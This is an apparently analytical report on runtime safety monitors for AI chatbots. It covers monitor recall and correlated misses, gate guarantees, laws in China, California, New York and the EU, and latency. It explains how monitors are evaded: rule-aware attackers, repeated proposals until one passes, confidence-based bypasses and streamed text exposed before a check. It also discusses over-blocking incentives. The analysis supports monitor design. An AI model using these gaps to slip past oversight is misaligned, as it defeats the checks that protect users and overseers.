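*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured a filter's recall on harmful answers that models had produced. The researchers sent 1,250 hand-written prompts, many of them harmful, to two OpenAI models with outside filtering switched off. People judged 46 of the answers harmful. Microsoft's production text filter checked the answers and missed 30 of the 46, a recall of 35%. At that recall, the check in the worked example would let through 65 violations a day instead of 5,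 and the break-even harm would be $122.

Adding a second monitor runs into the same problem. If two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of violations and their misses have correlation φ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Multiplying the miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate only when φ, the correlation between the checks' misses, is zero. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions by AI agents that a monitor should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of the judges both missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

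Adding the rules helped more than adding another language model because the rules made different mistakes from the models. An extra rule pack cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang couldn't determine how many of the judges' shared misses came from the models being similar and how many from cases that are hard for any monitor. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the monitors, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

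Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which a majority vote among programs written by five models gave less than half the reliability gain expected if their errors were independent. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Shared causes of failure limit how far extra monitors can reduce the combined miss rate. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, considers a fault, such as a gap in common training data, that can make every monitor fail at once. If that can happen for 1% of violations, two monitors that otherwise each miss 5% independently may together miss up to 1.25%. Adding more monitors of the same kind can't bring the guaranteed maximum miss rate below 1%.

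### When one answer goes through many checks

False flags accumulate when a monitor checks an answer repeatedly. If each of n checks wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 20 checks that each wrongly flag 0.05% of safe answers, about 1% of safe answers would be flagged at least once. In the worked example, daily false flags would rise from 5,000 to almost 100,000, and the break-even harm would roughly double even if the total delay stayed the same. Consecutive checks often read much of the same text, so their errors tend to overlap and the actual rate will usually be lower. The evaluation of *SentGuard* (2026), a sentence-by-sentence monitor, measures this rate directly by counting a safe answer as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point.

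A developer can also set the threshold with whole answers in mind. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, run a monitor over a sample of safe answers and count each answer on which any check fires. They then pick the most sensitive threshold for which

(answers with a false alarm + 1) / (answers in the sample + 1)

stays within a chosen limit. This controls the false-flag rate on average across possible samples. A stricter version controls it with a chosen probability, but typically needs more data. Both versions assume that live answers resemble the sample. A limit of 0.05% would require at least 1,999 safe answers without a single false alarm, and the less sensitive threshold may miss more violations.

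Combining different checks can produce errors that none of them makes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts designed as counterparts to harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. That number would have been 81 if the safeguards had refused prompts independently of one another. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, partly because some safeguards altered the prompt or the generator's instructions. The generator was Vicuna-7B, a small and old model, so the exact figures may not apply to current services.

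### Setting a cap on risk instead

Under the expected-cost rule, enough small delays can outweigh any harm. Many people would accept that for rude remarks but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. The alternative is for a developer or regulator to set a fixed cap on the rate of violations reaching users, p × (1 − r), and compare expected costs only among systems that stay within the cap.

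For catastrophic misuse, Eslamimehr proposes that the system first rule out any response whose estimated risk is above a ceiling, and only then consider delay, wrongly refused requests and the burden on reviewers. If every response is above the ceiling, the system should choose the least risky one that the law allows.

A cap is attractive for catastrophic harms because the expected-cost rule multiplies guesses. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a minimum for the expected loss per use: the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets a violation past the monitor, times the loss that follows. If these are one in a billion, one in two and $100 million, this minimum is 5 cents per answer, over 100 times the cost of the check in the worked example. If attackers are a thousand times rarer, the minimum is only about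 an eighth of the check's cost. A developer is unlikely to know the rate of attackers well enough to tell which figure applies.

Choosing the number for a cap is a problem. A cap on the violation rate also allows more violations as traffic grows, and by the rule of three, verifying a very low cap takes many test samples.

A cap on missed violations can also obscure the high cost of meeting it. Suppose the service in the worked example may let through only one violation a day, which would require a monitor with 99% recall. If that monitor took a full second, the extra waiting would cost $16,000 a day, or $4,000 for each of the four additional violations caught.

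Hu and colleagues show that the tradeoff can worsen abruptly. They compared filter placements by the share of prompts that got a safe, relevant answer and the share that got a harmful one.

| What the filter reads | Safe, relevant answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Answers only | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Prompts only | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Prompts and answers | 45.8% | 0.96% |

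The developer can meet a 2.5% cap on harmful answers by filtering only the answers. With a 2% cap, the best remaining option is to filter only the prompts, which loses about 34 useful answers for each additional harmful one it prevents. No option meets a 0.9% cap. These prompts deliberately included a lot of harmful content. On ToxicChat, a public dataset, the options ranked in the same order, but switching from filtering answers to filtering prompts reduced the share of useful answers by only 8 percentage points.

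Allowing for uncertainty can make a cap on risk unworkable. Eslamimehr allows for it by mixing the estimated risk with a small share of the worst-case risk. If that share is 1% and the worst case for every answer is counted as a total catastrophe, every answer has a risk score of at least 1%, so a cap of 0.5% would block them all. Amer and colleagues argue that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because the blocked text may include a warning or a remedy that somebody needs.

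### A guarantee that holds for any generator

With either method, changing the generator can make the developer's calculations wrong, because p, r or both may change. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when a check can give a guarantee that still holds after such a change. They study control systems, such as those for robots, in which a generator proposes actions and a gate either admits each one or switches to a safe fallback.

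Their gate computes a set of actions that are all meant to be safe in the current situation and admits only those, so even a badly trained or hostile generator has to choose from that set. If the chance that the set contains any unsafe action is at most a, no generator can get an unsafe action through at that step with a probability above a. Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every generator requires the whole set to be safe with probability at least 1 − a. This guarantee doesn't involve the base rate p.

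Testing each proposal separately is weaker, even with a low error rate, because a generator can keep submitting proposals until one passes. If a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after 50.

The guarantee also requires every action to pass through the gate. The generator must not be able to bypass the check, for example through a rule that waives it when the generator reports high confidence. The designers must also have shown in advance that the fallback is safe. Even then, the risks add up. If the set is unsafe with probability one in a billion at each decision, the total risk over 10 million decisions is at most 1% plus the chance that the designers' safety argument fails. A poor generator makes the system less useful because the gate switches to the fallback more often.

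The assistant with 500 prewritten answers nearly meets these conditions if its fallback is a standard refusal and each answer is safe in any conversation where the assistant might use it.

Free text is much harder to monitor. Amer and colleagues prove that if a generator can produce any string of text, a monitor can block every violation and pass everything else only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on all computer programs that would ever take a harmful action is not. Any monitor that blocks every such program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show that errors are common in practice, and it doesn't apply to answers of limited length. A perfect monitor for those answers exists in principle, but no general method can construct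 one for every length limit.

A monitor may also lack the information it needs. For example, a rule might allow a pharmacist, but not a poisoner, to get an answer about a toxic dose, and both might ask in identical words. Wan and colleagues prove that if a monitor can't distinguish two situations, its chance of wrongly allowing an action in one and its chance of wrongly refusing it in the other must add up to at least 100%. A monitor that receives only the text and allows the answer for the pharmacist 90% of the time will therefore allow it for the poisoner at least 90% of the time.

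A classifier that scores free text normally has a measured error rate, which can change with the generator and the number of attempts. For rules about the meaning or effect of text, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. They also recommend naming who will review the mistakes.

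## What laws, standards and company policies require

Some laws and policies on AI-generated text set an outcome, such as a maximum share of bad answers. Others require a process, such as keeping a plan for handling conversations about suicide, or a specific technical check, such as a keyword filter on users' messages. A developer whose system does well in offline tests may already meet a required outcome, but must still run any check the rules specify. If the rules require a process, the developer can usually decide whether it needs a runtime monitor.

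### China's 90% pass mark

Of the texts in this section, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains the most numbers. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public and took effect on November 1, 2025. It sets an outcome that the generator must achieve and names checks for the running service.

The outcome duty requires at least 90% of the generator's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. For services such as medical information, they also include answers that are grossly inaccurate or no help to the user. The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering.

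Appendix B describes the test. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software such as a keyword list or classifier grades the answers to at least 1,000. Both results must reach 90%.

A generator can therefore pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. It can also pass while failing completely on one subject, because the mark is an average. Only 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions (2.5%) have to cover the promotion of terrorism or extremism, so a generator that answered all of those badly and everything else well would score about 97.5%.

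Most user prompts are nothing like these questions, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be far below 10%. But if 1% do resemble them, and the generator answers a tenth of those badly, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would produce 10,000 bad ones. Its later safeguards would have to stop 99% of them to bring the number down to 100.

Section 6 of the standard covers those later safeguards. Providers must detect illegal or "unhealthy" input using keywords, classification models and other means. They must also announce rules for suspending service to users who keep entering it, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Section 5 also requires providers to monitor inputs continuously for attacks on the model.

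Output checks are specified only for models that run on the user's own device. These models need a security module that reviews the generated text, for example with keyword libraries, and keeps logs. For a chatbot that runs in a data centre, section 6 specifies a check on what users type but not on each answer. The harmless question about a garden pesticide would pass that check, even though its answer turns into a synthesis route.

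Appendix B also requires a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, but sets no minimum recall. A reviewer assesses the input check by reading the technical documents and confirming that a detection mechanism exists, so a poor filter could pass if it is well documented.

The standard limits over-refusal by the generator but sets no equivalent limit for the filters. The generator must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include sensitive but legitimate subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity and health.

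The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, while mandatory Chinese standards have the prefix GB alone. But the text uses "shall" often, and according to its introduction it supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion. A provider that needs to register may have little practical choice about following it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

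### Self-harm rules in California and New York

California and New York started from a narrower problem, chatbots that talk with people about suicide. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", systems that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with the user. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition can include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119* (2026).

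California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars an operator from letting a chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

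This is a duty to follow a process. An operator probably couldn't make such referrals without some live inspection of conversations, but the law doesn't specify how to design the check. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law doesn't define.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. The count will be a poor measure of accuracy. If 1,000 users were in danger, an operator that reports 1,000 referrals might have reached 950 of them and made 50 mistaken referrals, or reached 80 and made 920 mistaken referrals.

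A person who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of either the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). It requires an AI companion to have a protocol of "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when it detects either (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

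New York explicitly requires detection in the user's messages, while California's wording also covers what the chatbot writes. A monitor that reads only prompts could meet New York's requirement and still miss a chatbot that encourages self-harm in reply to a message with no obvious warning sign.

Enforcement differs too. The full New York law, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), lets the state's attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day but gives private individuals no right to sue. It also defines a companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

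### The 2026 laws

California's legislature also passed a stricter bill alongside SB 243. AB 1064 would have banned offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might lead to a total ban on minors using chatbots. His concern has some merit, because a generator may produce a particular kind of text so rarely that no practical number of tests could show it is incapable of doing so.

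Two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, followed in 2026. The Assembly passed AB 2023 by 66 votes to 8 in May, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 30 at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, SB 1119's author, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10. The bill had broad support, including from OpenAI, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

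The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's protocol for all users and adds duties for chatbots that children can use. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and summarise the results of any tests. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify that choice.

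The law also requires safeguards for the running service. Operators must have a crisis protocol to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child. They must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging disordered eating, claiming to be human and flattering a child excessively. A developer could use training, runtime monitors or both to try to prevent these behaviours.

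Under the signed text, an operator that determines a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is more flexible than the duty Lecher describes, which is to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Once the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable.

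Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for breaches of the main safeguards, but only if the child suffered actual harm. The $1,000 minimum in SB 243 does not apply.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's separate protections for users known to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. New California laws usually take effect on January 1, so those protections appear to lapse six months before their replacements begin. The suicide protocol remains in force during that gap.

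New York then took an approach closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed. A second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bars companies from offering minors a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. The attorney general can also seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

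New York's law comes closer to requiring an outcome, because it prohibits the features themselves. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that these include encouraging self-harm and sexually explicit conversation. The ban also protects any user whose age the company hasn't checked. Providers will have to offer several ways to verify age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

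The new law covers far more chatbots than New York's first one. A customer-service bot is exempt only if it "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose", according to the bill text quoted in Bot Mutiny. A company that relies on this exemption may need a runtime check to keep the bot on topic.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its accompanying code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, gives providers of the most advanced general-purpose models one way to comply with their duties under the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet those duties and show by other means that it has done so. The chapter's lead drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

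Signatories commit mainly to a process of writing a safety framework, deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, assessing each model before release and continuing to monitor it afterwards. The code lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a possible safeguard, along with others such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Companies can choose their safeguards, provided these suit the risk and withstand attack, so a company could in principle comply without a runtime filter.

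Under the code's principles, a developer's effort should be proportionate to the risk, and the developer needn't repeat an assessment that still applies. But appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A test sample of ordinary size can't conclusively rule out a rare violation, even if the sample contains none.

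The code lets a provider replace a safety check with a more efficient method if it can show that the method is at least as safe. It also encourages methods that, for example, block dangerous biology without unduly reducing help with beneficial research.

### What companies promise

Some companies adopted checks before any law required them. The California committee's analysis lists several measures that followed lawsuits or growing concern about children. Snap blocked drug-related keywords in its My AI chatbot. OpenAI announced that it would notify parents with linked accounts when its system detected a teenager in acute distress. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, announced a ban on users under 18.

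Anthropic made a more formal commitment on weapons. In May 2025 it published a report on the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and could block them. Anthropic adopted these safeguards because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them under the company's own policy, though it hadn't established that the model was.

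Anthropic chose real-time classifiers because it was worried about people who would search for jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Training a model to refuse doesn't reliably stop them, and checking the text afterwards would be too late. Anthropic limited the classifiers to a narrow class of weapons-related text, which limits how many ordinary users they affect.

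The policy behind that decision has since become less rigid. The 2025 version tied each capability threshold to a required set of safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts more weight on published risk reports. Anthropic can revise this policy itself, which it could not do with a statute.

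### Accuracy and delay

The table compares the duties whose wording bears most directly on runtime checks.

| Duty | Kind | Runtime check | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: clean model output | Outcome | None, applies before filtering | 90% on test questions | No limit |
| China: screening of user input | Named check | Keywords, classifiers and other means | No figure | No limit |
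| China: screening on a user's device | Named check | Keyword libraries or similar, on answers | No figure | No limit |
| California SB 243: suicide protocol | Process | Implied | "Evidence-based methods" | No limit |
| California SB 1119: child safeguards | Process | Implied | "Reasonable measures" | "Timely" crisis referral |
| New York: companion protocol | Process | Detection in users' messages | "Reasonable efforts" | No limit |
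| EU code: risk mitigation | Process | Filtering given as an example | No figure | No limit |

None of these duties specifies a recall, a false-flag rate or a latency limit for a runtime monitor. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a non-binding letter to AI companies. The committee's analysis reproduces the letter's suggestion that companies might respond to high-risk outputs within 24 hours, a target that applies to reviewing incidents after they happen.

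A requirement's wording affects whether a check can run after the text is displayed. A crisis referral that appears a few seconds after an answer could well count as timely, but a check after display can't satisfy a duty to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. For that duty, the developer has to check the text before display or show that other measures were reasonable.

### Why require a check after good tests

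A company can be held liable over a single user's conversations with its chatbot, and showing that the chatbot's average violation rate was very low does little to help in such a case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian after whom SB 1119 is named, died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. In a Florida case over the death of a 14-year-old, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the product-liability claim proceed. The parties later settled.

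The expected-cost rule can include this liability. In the previous section's example, the check paid for itself if each violation it caught would have done $45 of harm. At SB 243's minimum of $1,000, the check would pay for itself if 1 in 22 of those violations would otherwise have led to a successful claim. Harmful violations that lead to no claim cost the company nothing, which is a reason to require checks by law.

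A small percentage of users can be a large number of people. The committee's analysis cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of OpenAI's weekly users may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Those signs appear in users' messages, so testing the generator before release can't identify who will send them.

Another argument for requiring runtime checks is that generators change. China's standard requires a new in-house assessment after an important update, and SB 1119 requires one before a substantial modification. Both leave smaller changes to the developer's judgment. A runtime check keeps operating through both large and small changes, but its recall and false-flag rate may shift with the generator, so it also needs retesting.

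Runtime checks also leave records that an outsider can audit. SB 1119 requires an auditor to describe how an operator tested whether its safeguards work. That description is more useful than SB 243's count of referrals, and the requirement gives operators a reason to measure recall and false flags, even though the law sets no target for either.

Records from safety checks can also count against a company. An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it hadn't alerted the police, according to the committee's analysis. A company that ran no checks would have had no flag to explain, which may discourage companies from running checks voluntarily. A mandate would require companies to run them, but it would also need to specify what a company should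 do with a flag.

### Objections and replies

#### Over-blocking

Heavy penalties for missed violations and none for wrong blocks encourage operators to block too much. Suppose an operator expected to pay $5,000 for every missed violation and put the cost of a wrong block at $0.05. By the threshold formula in the previous section, it would minimize its expected costs by blocking any answer with more than a 0.001% chance of being a violation. Few monitors can estimate such small probabilities, so the operator might simply block whole subjects.

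The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that a ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child doesn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith conversation. A chatbot could comply with that rule by refusing all questions about health, but it then couldn't help a child who asked about asthma.

SB 1119 reduces the pressure to over-block by requiring reasonable measures, so one missed violation doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. It also protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But neither California law limits how often a monitor may wrongly block an answer. China caps wrongful refusals at 5%, and extending that kind of cap to filters would address over-blocking more directly.

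In the United States, the same worry also raises a constitutional question about free speech. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that an earlier ban on excessive "sycophancy", or telling users what they want to hear, was vague enough to invite censorship. In the committee staff's view, the government can restrict an AI system operating on its own without infringing anyone's speech rights. Courts have only begun to consider the question.

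#### Privacy

To detect suicidal thoughts, an operator may have to analyse conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. SB 243 keeps personal details out of the annual reports but doesn't limit what the operator may store.

A monitor can score a message and then discard it, which adds little privacy risk if the service already processes the text. Auditing is harder to reconcile with privacy, because nobody can verify a flag on a deleted conversation. SB 1119 requires an operator to preserve the relevant records for at least three years once it has alerted a parent about a threat of suicide, or knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations. For other conversations, an operator could keep a small random sample for testing and only the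 scores for the rest.

#### Cost to small operators

The American Innovators Network also argued that audits and annual risk assessments would cost startups disproportionately. Computing is a minor part of the cost. At the price of $72 per million reviews used earlier, a service that gives 1,000 answers a day would pay about 7 cents a day. The larger costs, such as legal advice, staff to handle flags and an outside auditor, aren't much lower for a service with few users.

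The final version of SB 1119 partly met the objection. The version the committee analysed in July required an audit every year, but the signed law requires one every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. They still need a crisis protocol and reasonable measures, which makes sense because a child can come to harm on a small service as easily as on a large one. But the exemption means many companion-chatbot companies will go years without an outside check on whether their safeguards work.

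#### Vague standards

One definition of harm in SB 1119 is severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child". The Chamber's coalition called this nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that operators might need two crisis protocols for the same conversation, one under each California law. It also pointed out that the state had no data yet on whether SB 243 was working.

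The legislature replaced the ban on excessive sycophancy with one on flattery "disproportionate to the context", and the duty to prevent the listed behaviour with a duty to take reasonable measures. These changes make the law easier to comply with, but not much more precise. TechNet's point about evidence is also still valid, since the first SB 243 reports aren't due until 2027 and will contain referral counts, not error rates.

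Precise rules also have problems. China's requirement for 10,000 keywords is easy to verify, but a keyword library of that size could still miss most violations. Whether a monitor met a fixed recall target would depend on which test set the regulator chose, and a fixed time limit might rule out an accurate but slow monitor. A more workable rule would let operators set their own targets but require them to publish their monitors' recall, false-flag rate and delay at the threshold used on live text. An auditor would check these figures on a sample.

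## How much delay checks add

The earlier example assumed that a check adds 0.2 seconds to each answer. Published times for a single check range from about 20 milliseconds to more than 7 seconds. How a service releases its text can affect the delay more than the speed of its monitor does.

### Where the time goes

The text first has to travel over a network to the machine that runs the monitor. Pal and colleagues, who built a monitor for Uber's customer-facing assistants, wanted 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. They tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving overhead kept those models from meeting the target consistently, so the team ran an open model on Uber's own machines instead.

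Text may have to wait in a queue before it is checked. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and checking times are both random, the average delay, including the check itself, is the average checking time divided by the share of time the machine is idle. A check that takes 20 milliseconds without a queue would average 40 milliseconds on a machine that is busy half the time and 200 on one that is busy 90% of the time. Real monitors often process requests in batches, so they won't follow this formula exactly, but their delays also rise steeply near full capacity.

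Next, the monitor reads the text. A language model takes longer to read a longer text. *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on a monitor for streamed answers, reports that with the monitor off, the generator took 25 milliseconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt and 203 milliseconds after a 2,048-token prompt, or about 9 milliseconds for every extra 100 tokens. A monitor built on a language model also slows down as its input grows, and it usually has to read a long content policy as well. In Uber's system, the fixed instructions and policy make up about 93% of what the monitor reads. They are the same for every request, so the server stores the results of reading them and processes only the new part.

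A verdict takes very little time to produce if it is a single token, as it is at Uber. An explanation takes longer to write, but the service doesn't have to wait for it. The monitor in *Protect* (2025) gives its verdict first, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text, and then writes an explanation for the logs.

A larger monitor can be faster than a smaller one. When Pal and colleagues compared models, one with 30 billion parameters had a median delay of 95 milliseconds, and one with 8 billion had a median of 170 milliseconds. The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

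A service that needs several checks can run them in parallel, so that five 50-millisecond checks take about 50 milliseconds instead of 250. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co, another parallel check adds no delay unless it is slower than the slowest existing one. That is roughly true of typical delays, but tail latency still rises because every extra check is another chance of a slow reply, as in the earlier example of an answer checked in ten chunks.

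An output check also has to wait for the generator to write enough text to judge. This wait is often the longest part of the delay, and a faster monitor can't shorten it.

### Checking the prompt while the generator starts

A prompt is complete when it arrives, so a service can start the monitor and the generator together and hold back the first words until the prompt passes. The user then waits for whichever takes longer. If the check takes 0.1 seconds and the first token takes 0.5, the wait is 0.5 seconds instead of 0.6. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that services can often hide the delay from input checks this way.

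If the generator starts before the monitor finishes, it wastes some work on prompts that the monitor then blocks. This is also a poor design for an assistant that can take actions, because it might book a ride before the monitor has checked the request. Like Uber's system, OpenAI's guardrails library runs its input checks first, even in its faster mode.

### One answer, timed

Suppose the generator produces its first token after 0.5 seconds and then writes 50 tokens a second. A 500-token answer takes about 10.5 seconds. The table compares ways of releasing it, assuming a check takes 0.3 seconds on the whole answer and 0.1 seconds on a chunk.

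| Design | First visible text | Whole answer visible | Unchecked tokens shown before a stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No output check | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | No stop |
| Hold the whole answer for one check | 10.8 s | 10.8 s | 0 |
| Check each 50-token chunk, then show it | 1.6 s | 10.6 s | 0 |
| Show text at once, check every 50 tokens | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | About 55 |

Holding the whole answer until it is checked delays the first words by 10.3 seconds but the end by only 0.3. A user who wants to copy a finished piece of code therefore waits only 0.3 seconds longer. Someone who reads from the top at a few words a second finishes about 10.3 seconds later, because they start late and read much more slowly than the generator writes.

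In the earlier cost example, with the other inputs unchanged, the break-even harm per violation is about $66 if the delay counts as 0.3 seconds and about $2,170 if it counts as 10.3 seconds.

With checked chunks, the time to first visible text is roughly

F + m/s + g

where F is the time to the first token, m the number of tokens in a chunk, s the number of tokens written per second and g the time for one check. Here that is 0.5 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.6 seconds. Doubling the monitor's speed would save only 0.05 seconds, while halving the chunk would save half a second. Smaller chunks give the monitor less context, however, which can make its verdicts less accurate.

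Showing text immediately removes the delay, but the user can see about m + s × g tokens before the check finishes. The generator writes all 50 tokens of the chunk before the check starts, and another 5 during the 0.1 seconds the check takes. The application can then delete the text from the screen, but the user may have already read or copied it.

Checked chunks can still expose the start of a violation that becomes recognisable only in a later chunk.

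#### Keeping up with the generator

The timeline assumes that the generator keeps writing during each check. If it paused instead, ten checks would add one second and the answer would end at about 11.5 seconds.

*SentGuard* compares pausing the generator for every check with letting it keep writing during checks. Its simulation replays answers averaging 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. Pausing adds 576 milliseconds per answer, while overlapping adds only 36, the time for the last check. This holds at writing speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the generator finishes chunks slightly faster than the monitor can check them, and the delay from overlapping checks rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

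These figures measure the delay at the end of the answer. The first chunk still has to be written and checked before anything appears, which at 50 tokens a second would delay the first words by about a quarter of a second.

A monitor falls further behind with every chunk if checking a chunk takes longer than writing one. If each check in the timeline took 1.5 seconds, the delay would grow by half a second per chunk, and the last chunk would appear at about 16.5 seconds. The service could avoid the backlog by checking several chunks at once on different machines, or by using chunks that take longer than 1.5 seconds to write.

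For monitors that check every token, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio, the time for one check divided by the generator's average time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token is due, so the service can stop that token. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond check has a ratio of 0.5. A 100-millisecond check has a ratio of 5, and about five more tokens go out before its verdict arrives. A slower generator lowers the ratio, so a ratio measured with a large model may not hold for a small one.

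### What two documented tools do

OpenAI's guardrails library offers the designs in the second and fourth rows of the timeline. By default it uses the one in the second row, which holds back the whole answer.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails also holds the whole answer by default, but its streaming mode can release the answer in checked chunks. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting made-up facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make it easier to miss a violation that spans two chunks. On the timeline above, the first words would appear after a little over 3 seconds with 128-token chunks and after about 4.6 seconds with 200-token chunks.

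Carrying over 50 tokens of context from the previous chunk helps only if those tokens include the relevant earlier words. For example, if a recipe names a chemical in its first paragraph and gives the dangerous step 300 tokens later, the monitor would still receive the two in separate chunks.

NVIDIA's sample settings avoid the delay by showing text before checking it. With a 200-token chunk and a 0.1-second check, a user could see about 205 tokens before the stream stops. Checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content from being exposed only if the check comes first. NVIDIA's post says that this method prevents exposure, but it also acknowledges that the user may already have received the objectionable text. In that case, the software sends an error message in the stream, and the developer has to write the code that removes or replaces the displayed text.

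### Published measurements

OpenAI has published delays for a check that looks for jailbreaks in conversations, using four of its 2025 models. The table lists them with figures from the other systems described so far.

| Source | What the figure covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
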